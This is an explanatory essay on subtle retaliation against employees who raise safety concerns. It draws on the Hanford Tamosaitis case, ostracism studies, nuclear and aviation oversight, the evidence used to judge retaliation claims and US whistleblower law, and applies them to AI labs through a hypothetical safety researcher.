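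The Ninth Circuit's original opinion said that URS had "stipulated" that retaliation took place. This was misleading, because URS had argued that it was not responsible even if there had been retaliation. The court changed the word to "assumed" in March 2015, as the amended opinion in *Tamosaitis v. URS Inc* (2015) records.

AECOM, which had bought URS, settled the case in August 2015 before it reached a jury. The settlement was $4.1 million, including about $1.1 million for emotional distress, according to ENR. AECOM said it wanted to avoid the cost and distraction of litigation and "strongly disagrees that it retaliated against him in any manner". Bechtel also denied retaliation, and a court dismissed his separate suit against the company. The emails make retaliation very likely, but no court has found that it happened.

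### What the project lost

Two weeks after his removal, Tamosaitis wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that oversees safety at sites like Hanford. The board interviewed 45 witnesses and examined more than 30,000 pages of documents. In *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2011), the board left his retaliation claim for others to judge and examined whether people on the project could raise safety problems. It concluded that managers at both the Energy Department and its contractors discouraged them from doing so.

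The Board found that the project already knew about the technical issues in Tamosaitis's letter and was tracking them, so his warnings were not lost when he was removed. But the project did lose a senior engineer who disputed that the issues were solved. A spokesperson for the Energy Department later told the Center for Public Integrity that "closed" meant only that there was a credible plan for dealing with what remained, and conceded that the word was badly chosen. Even when a concern is on a list of issues, somebody who understands it still has to object if a manager closes it too early.

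The Board's examples of delayed information concern other people's work. In July 2009 a Bechtel study found that radioactive particles at Hanford would settle out of the air at 0.1 to 0.3 centimetres per second, while the project's safety calculations used 1.0. Slower particles stay in the air longer and can travel further, so the calculations might have underestimated the danger to people outside the site. Two senior Energy Department officials testified that nobody had shared the study with them. In the autumn of 2010 one of them hired a consultant, who arrived at the same range more than a year after Bechtel had.

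The other example is a report on plutonium particles in the waste, which the project received in August 2010. It found that some particles could be larger than the plant's safety analysis assumed, which affects the risk of a chain reaction. Nobody acted on the report until February 2011. When the project reviewed it, the contractor running the tanks halted work on the affected ones.

Tamosaitis's removal cannot explain the first delay, which began a year earlier. The second delay began a month after he was removed, but the Board did not say that anyone had ignored the report out of fear. The same culture may have caused both the delays and his removal.

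The Board had better evidence that his removal frightened other people. It wrote that many saw his basement office as "a constant reminder" of what managers would do to someone who threatened the budget or schedule. Several witnesses said raising costly safety issues hurt a person's career and left them with less work on project teams. A high-ranking safety expert expected to be removed next, and a senior Energy Department official testified that this worry was justified. Another expert said employees did not use the official channel for concerns because they thought the people running it would "bury issues".

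An earlier Energy Department review also found employees who feared retaliation, but it said that most of the staff did not share their view. The Board objected that managers had escorted employees to their interviews, which is a good reason to distrust the reassuring answers. However, the Board did not say how many of its own witnesses were afraid, and the record of its investigation is not public. Fear was clearly a serious problem among those who dealt with safety questions, but nobody knows how common it was among other staff.

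Moving one specialist can do much more damage if it also scares the colleagues who could report the same problem. Suppose, for illustration, that three people understand a flaw and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6 per cent. If a manager moves one of them to unrelated work, the chance of silence rises to 16 per cent. If the move also frightens the other two, cutting each one's chance of reporting to 40 per cent, it rises to 36 per cent. Real colleagues influence each other, though, so they would tend to stay silent together. The effect is largest in specialised work, where few people understand any one problem.

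Tamosaitis's warnings eventually had consequences because he took them outside the project. The Energy Department ordered a full-scale test of the mixing system and stopped building two of the plant's main facilities. When he settled in 2015, construction of both was still suspended and the test was unfinished, the Los Angeles Times reported. The Board closed its recommendation on Hanford's safety culture only in July 2019, when its chairman wrote that the Energy Department had dealt with the underlying causes, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2019).

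### Effects on the person and on colleagues

Tamosaitis called the affair "something I lived with every minute of every day". He had been through a lawsuit and a layoff as well as his isolation in the basement, so isolation alone can't explain his distress. Researchers have tried to separate the effects of being ignored from those of open abuse.

O'Reilly, Robinson and colleagues (2015), in *Is Negative Attention Better Than No Attention?*, ran three studies comparing ostracism with harassment. In the first, employees judged ostracism more socially acceptable than harassment, less harmful and less likely to break their employer's rules. But in the second, a survey of people from a variety of organisations, ostracism was more strongly associated than harassment with a weak sense of belonging, poor wellbeing and negative attitudes to work. The third study found the same at one large organisation,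 a Canadian university according to Science 2.0, and then checked who had left three years later. Employees who had reported ostracism were significantly more likely to have left, but harassment did not predict departures.

The check on departures is the most valuable part of the study because it doesn't depend on what people say about their feelings. But it doesn't prove that ostracism drove people out. Someone who already dislikes a job may withdraw from colleagues, who then stop including them. Nor does it show that ostracism affects departures more than harassment does, since a real effect of harassment may have been too small or too rare to show up in the data. The researchers thought that people left because they no longer felt they belonged, but the evidence for this step fell short of the usual statistical standard.

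Ostracism in these studies includes very minor slights. The University of Ottawa's *Workplace ostracism can lead to employee turnover and health problems* (2014) gives examples such as an ignored greeting and a missing invitation to an informal gathering. A Cambridge University Press blog post reports that 73 per cent of employees in O'Reilly's sample had experienced at least one incident in the previous six months, and adds that people also exclude others by accident. Since most employees experience some ostracism, very little of it can be retaliation.

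Research on ostracism suggests that the social side of Ruth's exclusion from the launch review could harm her by itself. It doesn't show how much worse it is to be ignored and also left without meaningful work, as Tamosaitis was.

In the Ethics Resource Center's 2009 survey, the share of employees who felt engaged with their employer fell from 78 to 38 per cent if they perceived retaliation for reporting, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Study shows benefits of anti-retaliation policies* (2010). Among all reporters, it was 66 per cent. These figures are not quite consistent. If 15 per cent of reporters perceived retaliation and 38 per cent of them were engaged, about 71 per cent of the other reporters must have been engaged for the average to be 66. The gap between the two groups would then be about 33 points rather than 40, which is still very large.

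Disengaged employees may also be quicker to interpret a setback as retaliation, so retaliation may not have caused all of that gap. But the true effect could be larger than the survey suggests, because it missed reporters who had quit and not found new work. For the same reason, a turnover rate can't be calculated from it.

Colleagues who only watch can suffer too. In *How Witnessed Workplace Ostracism Relates to Employee Outcomes*, employees who saw a co-worker being ostracised were more likely to feel that their organisation treated people as objects, especially where it was supposed to be intolerant of mistreatment. In those organisations, witnesses also had more physical symptoms, less commitment and a stronger intention to leave. This may be because people feel more betrayed when an employer breaks its own rules. If staff see a colleague ostracised, an AI lab that advertises its policy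 against retaliation may therefore lose more trust than a lab without one.

Fear of retaliation can keep a problem hidden for a long time. In the 30 well-known cases that Beri and Baker studied, it had discouraged more than 40 per cent of the whistleblowers from speaking up. All of them eventually did, so the sample leaves out people whom fear silenced completely. The wrongdoing was usually continuous, and when its end was known, it had typically lasted about three years.

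### How nuclear and aviation oversight treats the problem

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear power stations, expects their operators to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment", where staff can raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation, intimidation, harassment or discrimination. The Board applied the same idea to the Hanford project and found that it lacked such an environment. This matters because inspectors can't watch every pump and calculation. They rely on staff to tell them about problems, and they lose that information when staff are afraid to speak.

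If the commission sees signs that workers at a plant have become reluctant to speak up, it can send the operator a "chilling effect" letter to set out the concern and ask what the operator is doing about it. The commission does not first have to prove that a manager punished a particular person, so the letters are well suited to subtle retaliation. An investigator may never establish why a manager moved an engineer to a basement, but can find out fairly quickly whether the engineer's colleagues now keep their doubts to themselves. A letter does not help the engineer, who still has to prove a claim of retaliation separately.

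American aviation regulators rely even more heavily on company staff. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets certain Boeing employees, called unit members, approve parts of the company's work on the agency's behalf. Boeing pays their salaries, though their decisions can go against its interests. After two crashes of the 737 Max, Congress ordered a review of this system by an expert panel. The panel's report, which the FAA published in February 2024, drew on more than 4,000 pages of company documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews. Unit members were among those who doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation.

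6abc's *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation* (2024) reports that some Boeing employees told an FAA-appointed panel that managers had treated them differently and sometimes reassigned them. ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* reports that others did not get a raise they expected after bringing up safety concerns. Boeing responded that it strictly prohibits retaliation. These are employees' accounts, and a missing raise can have many causes.

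The panel's main conclusion did not depend on whether those accounts were right. Boeing had already reorganised the management of unit members, and the panel agreed that this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But it found that opportunities remained, "particularly with regards to salary and furlough ranking", as The Air Current quotes the report. (A furlough ranking helps determine who is laid off first.) Boeing could leave an employee's formal authority intact and still use salary or furlough ranking to penalise them for exercising it. The panel treated this possibility as a weakness in the system.

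The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). In April 2024, two months after the panel reported, the engineers' union SPEEA (2024) alleged that managers had retaliated against two unit members who insisted that Boeing re-examine earlier engineering work on the 777 and 787 in light of new FAA advice. One of them quit over his treatment. The union needed a report on the incident that Boeing had sent to the FAA so that it could appeal on behalf of the other engineer, and it complained to the federal labour board to obtain it. The union's account is one side of the dispute, but it illustrates how even a strong union can lack the documents it needs.

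### Which lessons apply to AI labs?

The effect on colleagues probably carries over best to AI labs, since it depends on how people react to seeing someone punished rather than on the technology. For example, the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said that colleagues were afraid. The fields also share schedule pressure. In the 2009 American survey, 59 per cent of reporters who felt extreme pressure to compromise standards perceived retaliation, compared with 15 per cent of all reporters. The same people answered both questions, and someone who feels mistreated may describe everything about an employer more harshly. But the pattern matches Hanford, where the dispute began with a deadline and a fee, and a lab racing to launch a model is under similar pressure.

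The Boeing panel's point about salaries applies to labs too. A safety researcher with a guaranteed seat in the launch review has little independence there if the product managers she opposes also decide her performance rating and equity.

The protections are much harder to transfer. The nuclear regulator stations resident inspectors at operating power plants, so a frightened engineer can speak to one without writing to Washington. AI labs have no equivalent. Boeing's unit members get their authority from the FAA, whereas someone like Ruth usually has only the authority her employer gave her. Her company can take that authority back by changing its launch procedure, possibly without any regulator noticing.

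Labs also have less time to recover from a mistake. The particle report at Hanford sat unread for six months, but the plant was still years from handling any waste, so there was time to change the design. Ruth's company launched its model on the planned date, within weeks of her warning. If her test results had gone unread for six months, the public would have been using the model for most of that time.

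A sought-after AI researcher can find another job far more easily than Tamosaitis, who seemed for a while to have been shut out of his industry. This limits the harm to her career, but her old lab still loses what she knew about its models, and confidentiality agreements may prevent her from telling anyone else.

Finally, warnings about AI are often harder to check. At Hanford, a consultant could compare the missing study with his own work and get the same range of speeds. Experts still disagree about how to test an AI model for dangerous abilities and what result should stop a launch. So a lab manager can reject a researcher's warning in good faith more easily than a Hanford manager could, and an inspector would find it harder to tell honest disagreement from suppression.

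## How can retaliation be told apart from an ordinary reorganisation?

Ruth's company could have moved her three colleagues because of her message or because a product team needed engineers, and the transfer notices would look the same either way. AI labs reorganise so often that many people who raise a concern would have gone through a reorganisation soon afterwards anyway. Chips are so scarce that a lab that refuses them to someone can nearly always name another project that needed them. Martin (1999) warns in *The whistleblower's handbook* that more than one explanation may fit the same facts, so anyone who suspects wrongdoing needs further evidence to choose between them. The most useful evidence is anything that would be unusual if the change had an innocent cause.

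OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, also investigates retaliation complaints under about 25 federal laws. Under its manual, investigators must establish that the employee raised a protected concern, that the employer knew or suspected this, that she suffered an adverse action, and that the concern at least partly caused the action. *Investigations*, a chapter of an older guide for the US Defense Department's inspectors general, sets out nearly the same four requirements. The causal link is usually the hardest to establish because few managers write down that they are punishing someone. Investigators have to infer the motive from circumstances, all of which can mislead them.

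### What the decision-maker knew, and when

A manager can't punish someone for a concern he has never heard of. For OSHA, it is enough that the employer suspected the employee of raising the concern, and investigators can infer either suspicion or knowledge. If a complaint concerns the only lathe in a factory, the employer can easily guess that the only lathe operator made it. A lab could just as easily guess who made an anonymous complaint about a test that only one person runs.

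A director may approve an employee's transfer without knowing that the employee raised a concern, because a junior supervisor who resented the concern recommended the move. OSHA then treats the supervisor's knowledge and motive as the director's, which lawyers call the cat's paw theory. *Investigations* therefore tells investigators to ask everyone who recommended or influenced the decision what they proposed and why. In Ruth's case, that includes whoever drafted the compute table before the executives met.

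A manager must know about a concern to retaliate for it, but that knowledge is weak evidence of retaliation. Ruth wrote to the executives in charge, so they probably all knew about her concern, whether or not any of them resented it. Signs of hostility are more informative. OSHA lists remarks that belittle the concern and a change in a manager's attitude afterwards, and *Investigations* asks whether the concern criticised the manager's own competence or integrity. The Hanford email that began "Walt is killing us" is about as clear as such evidence gets. Still, a manager may complain to a friend about the tone of a message and then divide the compute fairly, while a manager who does intend to retaliate may be careful to stay polite.

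A cut to someone's resources soon after they raise a concern looks suspicious, and retaliation often comes quickly. *Caught Between Conscience & Career* (Devine, Jones and colleagues), a guide from three American groups that support whistleblowers, cites a finding that 72 per cent of employees who suffered retaliation said it came within three weeks. The true share is probably lower, because people recognise retaliation more easily when it is quick.

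The value of timing as evidence depends on how often an innocent cut would come just as soon. Suppose a lab resets its compute budgets every 13 weeks, as OpenAI reportedly did, and an employee raises a concern on a random date. The chance that the next budget falls within three weeks is 3 in 13, or about 23 per cent. If 72 per cent of retaliatory cuts also came within three weeks, a cut that quick would be about three times as likely under retaliation as under an ordinary reset, which makes it moderately good evidence. But Ruth wrote at the end of March, just before the new quarter. Any cut in the April budget would have come within days of her message, whatever its cause, so the timing is almost no evidence of retaliation.

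Investigators also need the date of the decision, which may be much earlier than the announcement. If a draft organisation chart from February already showed Ruth's colleagues being moved, her message in March can't have caused the move, although an earlier objection might have. A long delay doesn't clear the employer either, because a manager who wants to avoid suspicion can wait for the next round of performance ratings. Guidance from the EEOC, the US commission that enforces laws against discrimination at work, cites a case in which an employee lost a job five years after filing a complaint, according to Epstein Becker Green's *EEOC Issues Final Retaliation Guidance*.

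### How the company treated other people

OSHA tells investigators to compare how the employer treated the employee with how it treated similar colleagues who raised no concern, and with how it treated her before she raised one. If she was transferred, they should also find out which posts were open at the time and whether similar colleagues were moved too. Suppose Ruth raises a concern and her company then moves testers off her team to work on a product. If it took testers from four other teams as well, the move looks ordinary. If it took them only from her team and advertised for new testers the same month, retaliation looks more likely.

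Labs often have too few similar teams for a good comparison. Suppose a shortage forces a lab to cut the compute of three of its 12 research teams. If it chose them by lottery, Ruth's team would have a one in four chance of losing compute, so the loss alone is weak evidence of retaliation. But suppose exactly three of the 12 team leaders had raised concerns, and their teams were the three that lost compute. A lottery would pick those three teams only once in 220 times.

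That makes coincidence a poor explanation, but retaliation isn't the only alternative. All three might lead safety teams, which raise most of the concerns and also do work that the company has decided to shrink. The dispute over OpenAI's Superalignment team presents the same difficulty. It would be most useful to compare their treatment with that of a safety team whose leader kept quiet and a product team whose leader objected. If the quiet safety team lost its compute too, the company was probably cutting safety research in general. If the outspoken product team also lost compute, speaking up looks like the more likely cause.

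A departure from usual procedure is another reason for suspicion. *Investigations* recommends checking how the manager handled similar cases in the past. If he acted differently this time, investigators have to explain the difference and judge whether his reasons are credible. They should look at the company's usual practice as well as its written rules. For example, if Timnit Gebru's colleagues were right that Google often waived the two-week review period, enforcing it against her was unusual.

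A young lab that keeps rewriting its procedures may have no usual practice to depart from, and anyone may skip a step in an emergency. Following procedure doesn't rule out retaliation, because a manager with good legal advice can follow every step correctly and still be punishing someone.

### Whether the explanation holds up

OSHA treats false or shifting explanations as possible evidence of pretext. If Ruth's company said in July that a product needed her engineers, and in December that it had broken up her team for poor performance, at least one of these explanations was incomplete. Suddenly punishing an old fault can also suggest pretext. In an example Martin invented, an employee questions a fee that her agency charges some clients, and within days her boss reprimands her over year-old client complaints. A good question from OSHA's manual is what discipline the employer imposed when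 it first learned of the problem. An employer that ignored a fault for a year needs a good reason for acting on it a few days after the employee raised a concern.

Explanations can also change for innocent reasons. A personnel officer may give a short explanation, the manager may give a longer one that adds detail without contradicting it, and a lawyer may later remove anything that would identify a colleague. Several people may have agreed to a decision for different reasons. This is partly why it is hard to assess the different reasons OpenAI reportedly gave the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026.

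An employer can also be honestly mistaken. OSHA asks whether the employer acted on an "actual but mistaken belief" that the employee had done something wrong. If Ruth's company cut her compute because a faulty dashboard showed that her team wasn't using it, that would be careless and unfair, but it wouldn't be retaliation. It is also a mistake to stop looking once a stated reason turns out to be true, because according to OSHA's manual it may be only one of several.

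Investigators can test many explanations by checking what happened next. If chips were short, Ruth's share should have gone to another project, and she should have had a fair chance of getting some back when new chips arrived. If a product needed her colleagues, they should now be working on it. If the company was saving money, it should not have hired replacements in August. Plans change, so a failed test doesn't prove retaliation, but it makes the innocent explanation much less convincing.

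Subtle retaliation often consists of many small losses, none of which proves much by itself. OSHA recognises that separate acts may together create a hostile workplace even if none would be serious enough alone. The EEOC accepts a "convincing mosaic" of evidence, which Winston & Strawn's *EEOC Issues Final Guidance on Employer Retaliation* describes as a combination from which someone can infer a retaliatory motive. *EEOC Retaliation Guidance, Part 3*, from the law firm Constangy, warns employers about "little things that add up", including suspicious timing and more frequent criticism. Considering small losses together is reasonable, but it can greatly exaggerate the evidence if one loss caused the others.

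### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that 1,000 employees of AI labs have each raised a concern, and that their employers retaliate against 200 of them. Before looking at any other evidence, an investigator should give each employee a 20 per cent chance of having suffered retaliation. Suppose also that the labs reassign 60 per cent of the employees they retaliate against and, because they reorganise often, 30 per cent of the others. That makes 120 reassignments in the retaliation cases and 240 in the rest, so only 33 per cent of the reassigned employees suffered retaliation.

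The investigator then checks whether the manager skipped the usual consultation with the personnel department. Managers skip it in 40 per cent of retaliation cases and 10 per cent of other cases, and in this example those rates are the same whether or not they reassign anyone. Managers skipped it for 48 reassigned employees who suffered retaliation and 24 who did not, so the chance of retaliation in these cases rises to 67 per cent.

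| What the investigator knows about an employee who raised a concern | Retaliation cases | Other cases | Chance of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| The company reassigned her | 120 | 240 | 33% |
| It reassigned her after the usual consultation | 72 | 216 | 25% |
| It reassigned her without the usual consultation | 48 | 24 | 67% |
| It reassigned her and she lost a launch review seat that only reassigned people lose | 80 | 80 | 50% |
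| It dismissed her | 40 | 16 | 71% |

The same calculation is quicker using odds. A 20 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 4. Each independent sign multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the sign is under retaliation than otherwise. The reassignment has a ratio of 2 and the skipped consultation has a ratio of 4. Together they raise the odds to 8 to 4, or 67 per cent.

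In this example, the companies dismiss 20 per cent of the employees they retaliate against and 2 per cent of the others, a ratio of 10. A dismissal alone therefore raises the chance of retaliation from 20 to 71 per cent, slightly more than the reassignment and the skipped consultation do together. Dismissal is better evidence because innocent reasons often lead the companies to reassign people but seldom to dismiss them.

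Multiplying the odds gives the wrong answer if the signs are not independent. Losing a seat in the launch review is also four times as likely under retaliation here, since it happens to 80 of the 200 employees who suffered retaliation and 80 of the other 800. But the seat belongs to the old job, so only reassigned people lose it. Half of the people who lost their seats suffered retaliation. An investigator who multiplied the odds by 2 for the reassignment and by 4 for the seat would count the reassignment twice and get 67 per cent.

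He could misread Ruth's file even more badly. She lost compute, missed her goals, got a poor rating and missed a promotion. If he treated these as four independent signs, each twice as likely under retaliation, the odds of retaliation would rise from 1:4 to 16:4, a probability of 80 per cent. But if losing compute automatically led to the other three, it would have done so even if the cut was innocent. Only the cut would then count as evidence, and the odds would be 2:4, a probability of 33 per cent.

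Two signs together can also be stronger evidence than multiplying their separate strengths would suggest. For example, people who move to a product team may normally get more compute for their new work. If almost nobody loses both their team and their compute in an innocent reorganisation, losing both is much stronger evidence of retaliation than losing either one.

These results depend on the starting chance of retaliation, which nobody knows for AI labs. A reassignment without the usual consultation would raise a starting chance of 5 per cent to only 30 per cent, but would raise one of 40 per cent to 84 per cent. The likelihood ratios are also guesses, and courts apply their own standards of proof. The calculation therefore cannot decide a real case, but it helps an investigator choose what to look for next, because one fact that is rare in innocent reorganisations is stronger evidence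 than ten that are common in every reorganisation.

### The employer's side

Some employees raise a concern after their managers have begun to criticise their work. They may be sincere, or they may hope that the concern will protect them. Either way, later steps in the performance process may look like a response to the concern. A manager who had planned in February to give an employee a formal warning in April shouldn't have to abandon the plan because the employee raised a concern in March. The concern may still have made the warning harsher, so investigators should compare the warning with the original plan.

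This problem affects statistics as well as individual cases. Devine and colleagues quote a 2018 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. It found that whistleblowers at the Department of Veterans Affairs were ten times as likely as other employees to face disciplinary action within a year of reporting misconduct. If the department would otherwise have disciplined both groups equally often, nine in ten of the disciplinary actions against whistleblowers happened because of their reports. But some whistleblowers may already have been in trouble when they reported, and a badly run hospital may have both more misconduct to report and more unfair discipline. The gap is alarming, but it doesn't show how much of the discipline was retaliation.

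OSHA also asks whether the employee's own productivity, attitude or actions changed after she raised the concern. Someone who feels ignored may become distracted or angry, and a company could reasonably respond to that. But Ruth's output fell because the company had taken away her compute, so the drop can't justify taking it away.

An employee may also honestly mistake an ordinary cut for retaliation. She knows what she lost but may never hear what other teams lost. If a lab cuts the compute of six teams and tells each leader privately, all six may remember a recent disagreement with an executive. At a company where people argue about safety every week, almost any cut will come soon after some objection.

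Managers often can't correct such a mistake without revealing something private. Ruth's colleagues may have moved because one of them had complained about another or someone was ill. A manager who refuses to discuss this may be protecting those people, so his silence is poor evidence of guilt. But a manager who did retaliate can also use confidentiality as an excuse. The best solution is to show the records to an independent investigator in confidence. According to National Law Review's *EEOC Releases New Guidance on Retaliation Claims*, the EEOC expects an employer to win if it produces credible evidence of a legitimate reason that the employee can't rebut.

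An employer may also point out that an official body has closed the complaint, but this is weak proof that there was no retaliation if nobody examined the evidence first. POGO's *Watchdog Finds Majority of Pentagon Whistleblowers Out of Luck* reports that the Defense Department's inspector general dismissed 91 per cent of complaints from civilians, contractors and subcontractors without an investigation in fiscal years 2013 to 2015. The Government Accountability Office also found that the inspector general had turned down many cases without interviewing the whistleblower. Some of those complaints may have had no merit, but it is hard for an office to judge that without speaking to the person who complained.

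### What to write down, and what not to copy

Ruth can make her case much easier to judge, whether or not the company retaliated, by keeping a dated log. Government Accountability Project's *Truth-Telling in the Military* (2026) advises service members to track retaliation as it happens. Each entry should say what happened, who was present, what reason they gave and whether a document exists. For example, Ruth might write that she asked for 20,000 chip-hours on 6 May and that the head of research refused on 9 May, saying that no team was getting extra. If a colleague tells her that another team did get extra, she should record it as hearsay. She should also record facts that help the company, such as a cut to a team whose leader had not spoken up. Notes she makes in May will be more credible than what she remembers in December, when she already knows about her poor rating.

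Written requests and refusals are especially useful because subtle retaliation leaves few documents. If someone refuses Ruth's request orally, she can send a polite email confirming the refusal and the reason, and asking whether her goal of eight studies still stands. A reply records the company's explanation before anyone has a reason to change it. If nobody replies, she can show that she asked. Asking about the goal also makes sense if the cut was innocent, since her manager may agree to change it.

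Ruth's earlier reviews and quotas show how the company treated her before she raised her concern. She had 100,000 chip-hours in the first quarter and finished both studies she had planned. If she had no record of this, the company could say that her team had always been weak. *Investigations* recommends a table with the witnesses and documents down the side and the four elements of retaliation along the top. An employee can make the same table. If the causation column is empty, she has a record of losses but no evidence of why they happened.

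Ruth should also avoid claiming more than she can prove. In Martin's invented example, Fred has tapes and photographs of a fraud at a trucking company. He then says that top management approved it, which is probably true but he can't prove it, and nobody believes the rest. Ruth can safely say that the company cut her compute days after her message, but she needs more evidence before she says why.

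Copying the allocation table could give the company a separate reason to dismiss Ruth, like the one Google gave for dismissing Margaret Mitchell. The table shows how the lab divides its compute, which competitors would like to know. Devine and colleagues warn that employers sometimes open retaliatory investigations and charge people with offences as minor as stealing pens. Copying a confidential file is much more serious, and may justify dismissal even at a company that isn't retaliating.

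Copying confidential files also makes retaliation harder to prove. In the worked example, a dismissal raised the probability that the lab was retaliating from 20 to 71 per cent, because dismissals without retaliation were rare. Suppose instead that, among employees who copy confidential files, the lab dismisses all those it wants to retaliate against and 80 per cent of the rest. A dismissal is then only 1.25 times as likely with retaliation as without it, and raises the probability from 20 to 24 per cent.

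It is safer for Ruth to note that a document exists, its date and who holds it. A lawyer or investigator can then ask the company to preserve it and hand it over. Her log should leave out test results and technical details so that she can keep it off her work laptop, which the company can lock at any time. Even a list of meetings and quotas could contain confidential information, so she should ask a lawyer where she may keep the log.

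Devine and colleagues urge readers to get legal advice before they act. If Ruth sees a lawyer before she sends her message, she can still choose its wording and recipient, which may determine whether the law protects her. She can also ask which documents she may keep before she copies any, and learn the filing deadlines in time to meet them.

Finding a lawyer may be difficult. According to *How to Stay Healthy and Well*, an anonymous guide for people in conflict with AI labs, several large law firms turned its writer away because an executive at the lab had already consulted them, which created a conflict of interest. Nobody has confirmed this account, and a large company may consult many firms for ordinary reasons. Still, it is sensible and easy to follow the guide's advice and ask a firm to confirm in writing that it has no conflict of interest before sharing any details.

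## Which laws reach retaliation that stops short of dismissal?

Most of the whistleblower laws that apply to AI labs cover far more than dismissal. If Ruth sued over her lost compute, team and launch review seat, she would have to show that the law protected her concern, that the harm was serious enough and that raising the concern helped cause the harm. Showing that the law protected her concern can be as hard as proving the cause, because much of what worries safety researchers is legal.

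### Was the concern protected?

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects an employee who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a law or regulation. As worded in the California Legislature's *Protected employee conduct* (SB 497, 2023), it covers reports to a government agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate. The protection applies even if reporting problems is part of her job, as it is for many safety researchers. It also applies if the employer retaliates because it thinks she may report a violation, which could matter in Devin Kim's suit, since he says xAI dismissed him shortly before a presentation on safety. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* that a report counts even if the recipient already knows about the violation.

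An employee who says "We should wait two weeks" isn't reporting a violation, so section 1102.5 doesn't cover the remark. Breaking a voluntary promise isn't normally illegal, so an employee who told OpenAI's executives in 2024 that they were breaking the 20 per cent compute pledge would probably have needed to show something more, such as that the company was using the pledge to deceive investors. The section also leaves employers free to act against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets, so a lab that accuses a researcher of mishandling its secrets can argue that the law doesn't apply to how it treated them.

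#### What SB 53 added

SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, took effect in January 2026 and widened the range of protected concerns, partly by making more conduct illegal. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that large developers must now publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach of these duties. A promise that would be voluntary in a blog post can therefore become binding if the company puts it in its framework. If OpenAI had put its compute pledge there, an employee could have reported the missing chips as a violation of the law.

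SB 53 also protects some reports of dangers that break no law, but only when a "covered employee" makes the report. The text published by FindLaw defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Ruth tests models for dangerous abilities, so she almost certainly qualifies. The engineer who maintains her testing software may not. LawAI thinks a court could read the definition broadly enough to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly enough to leave out part of the safety team. Contractors do not qualify, although labs often hire them to test models.

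The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must cause the harm by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. LawAI objects that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and neither would an attack directed by a person, however large. Few researchers can estimate deaths that precisely before a launch, so some will probably be unsure whether the law protects them and keep quiet.

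Protection also depends on whom the employee tells. According to the text of the section on FindLaw, SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague with authority to deal with the issue. The list does not include journalists or outside safety researchers. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. An employee may use it in good faith, but if the company works out who she is and retaliates, she is protected only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief.

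SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known examples, and only OpenAI had annual revenue above $500 million, the threshold for a "large" developer. The list has probably grown since, because companies keep training larger models.

#### New York and the RAISE Act

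New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, would suit Ruth better. It covers employees, former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It sets no minimum number of deaths. A warning that an untested model could help people make a nerve agent might qualify, but saying "we need more time" still would not.

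Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, New York's law on powerful AI models, in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The act has no separate whistleblower protection, but it should help employees indirectly, as SB 53's duties do in California, because reporting a breach of the act would count as reporting a violation of law under section 740.

#### Federal law and the bills before Congress

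The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private-sector employees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of companies with publicly traded shares who report suspected shareholder fraud, certain other frauds or breaches of the securities regulator's rules. The act covers an AI lab once the lab lists its shares. Ruth's objection to the launch date would not qualify. But if the company had told investors that it finished every safety test before a launch, and she told her manager that this was false, the act might well protect her. The later Dodd-Frank Act offers larger awards but protects only people who have reported to the securities regulator.

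Sarbanes-Oxley also covers some workers whom a public company doesn't employ directly. Congress amended it in 2010 to include employees of subsidiaries, after officials had dismissed many of their complaints because they worked for a subsidiary (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that it also covers employees of a public company's contractors.

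Federal law may also protect researchers at a lab with federal contracts. It covers contractors' employees who report, among other things, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and they can report it to a manager responsible for dealing with misconduct. Newsroom America reported that a Senate bill on contractors' whistleblower protections was on the House floor list for 30 November 2026.

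The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of the remaining gap. It would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report violations of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object to its requirement that the danger involve a "failure to appropriately respond", because a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however inadequate. If Ruth's company had added one extra test after her message, it could argue that it had responded appropriately and that the law no longer protected her. The bill also leaves out violations of state law, including SB 53.

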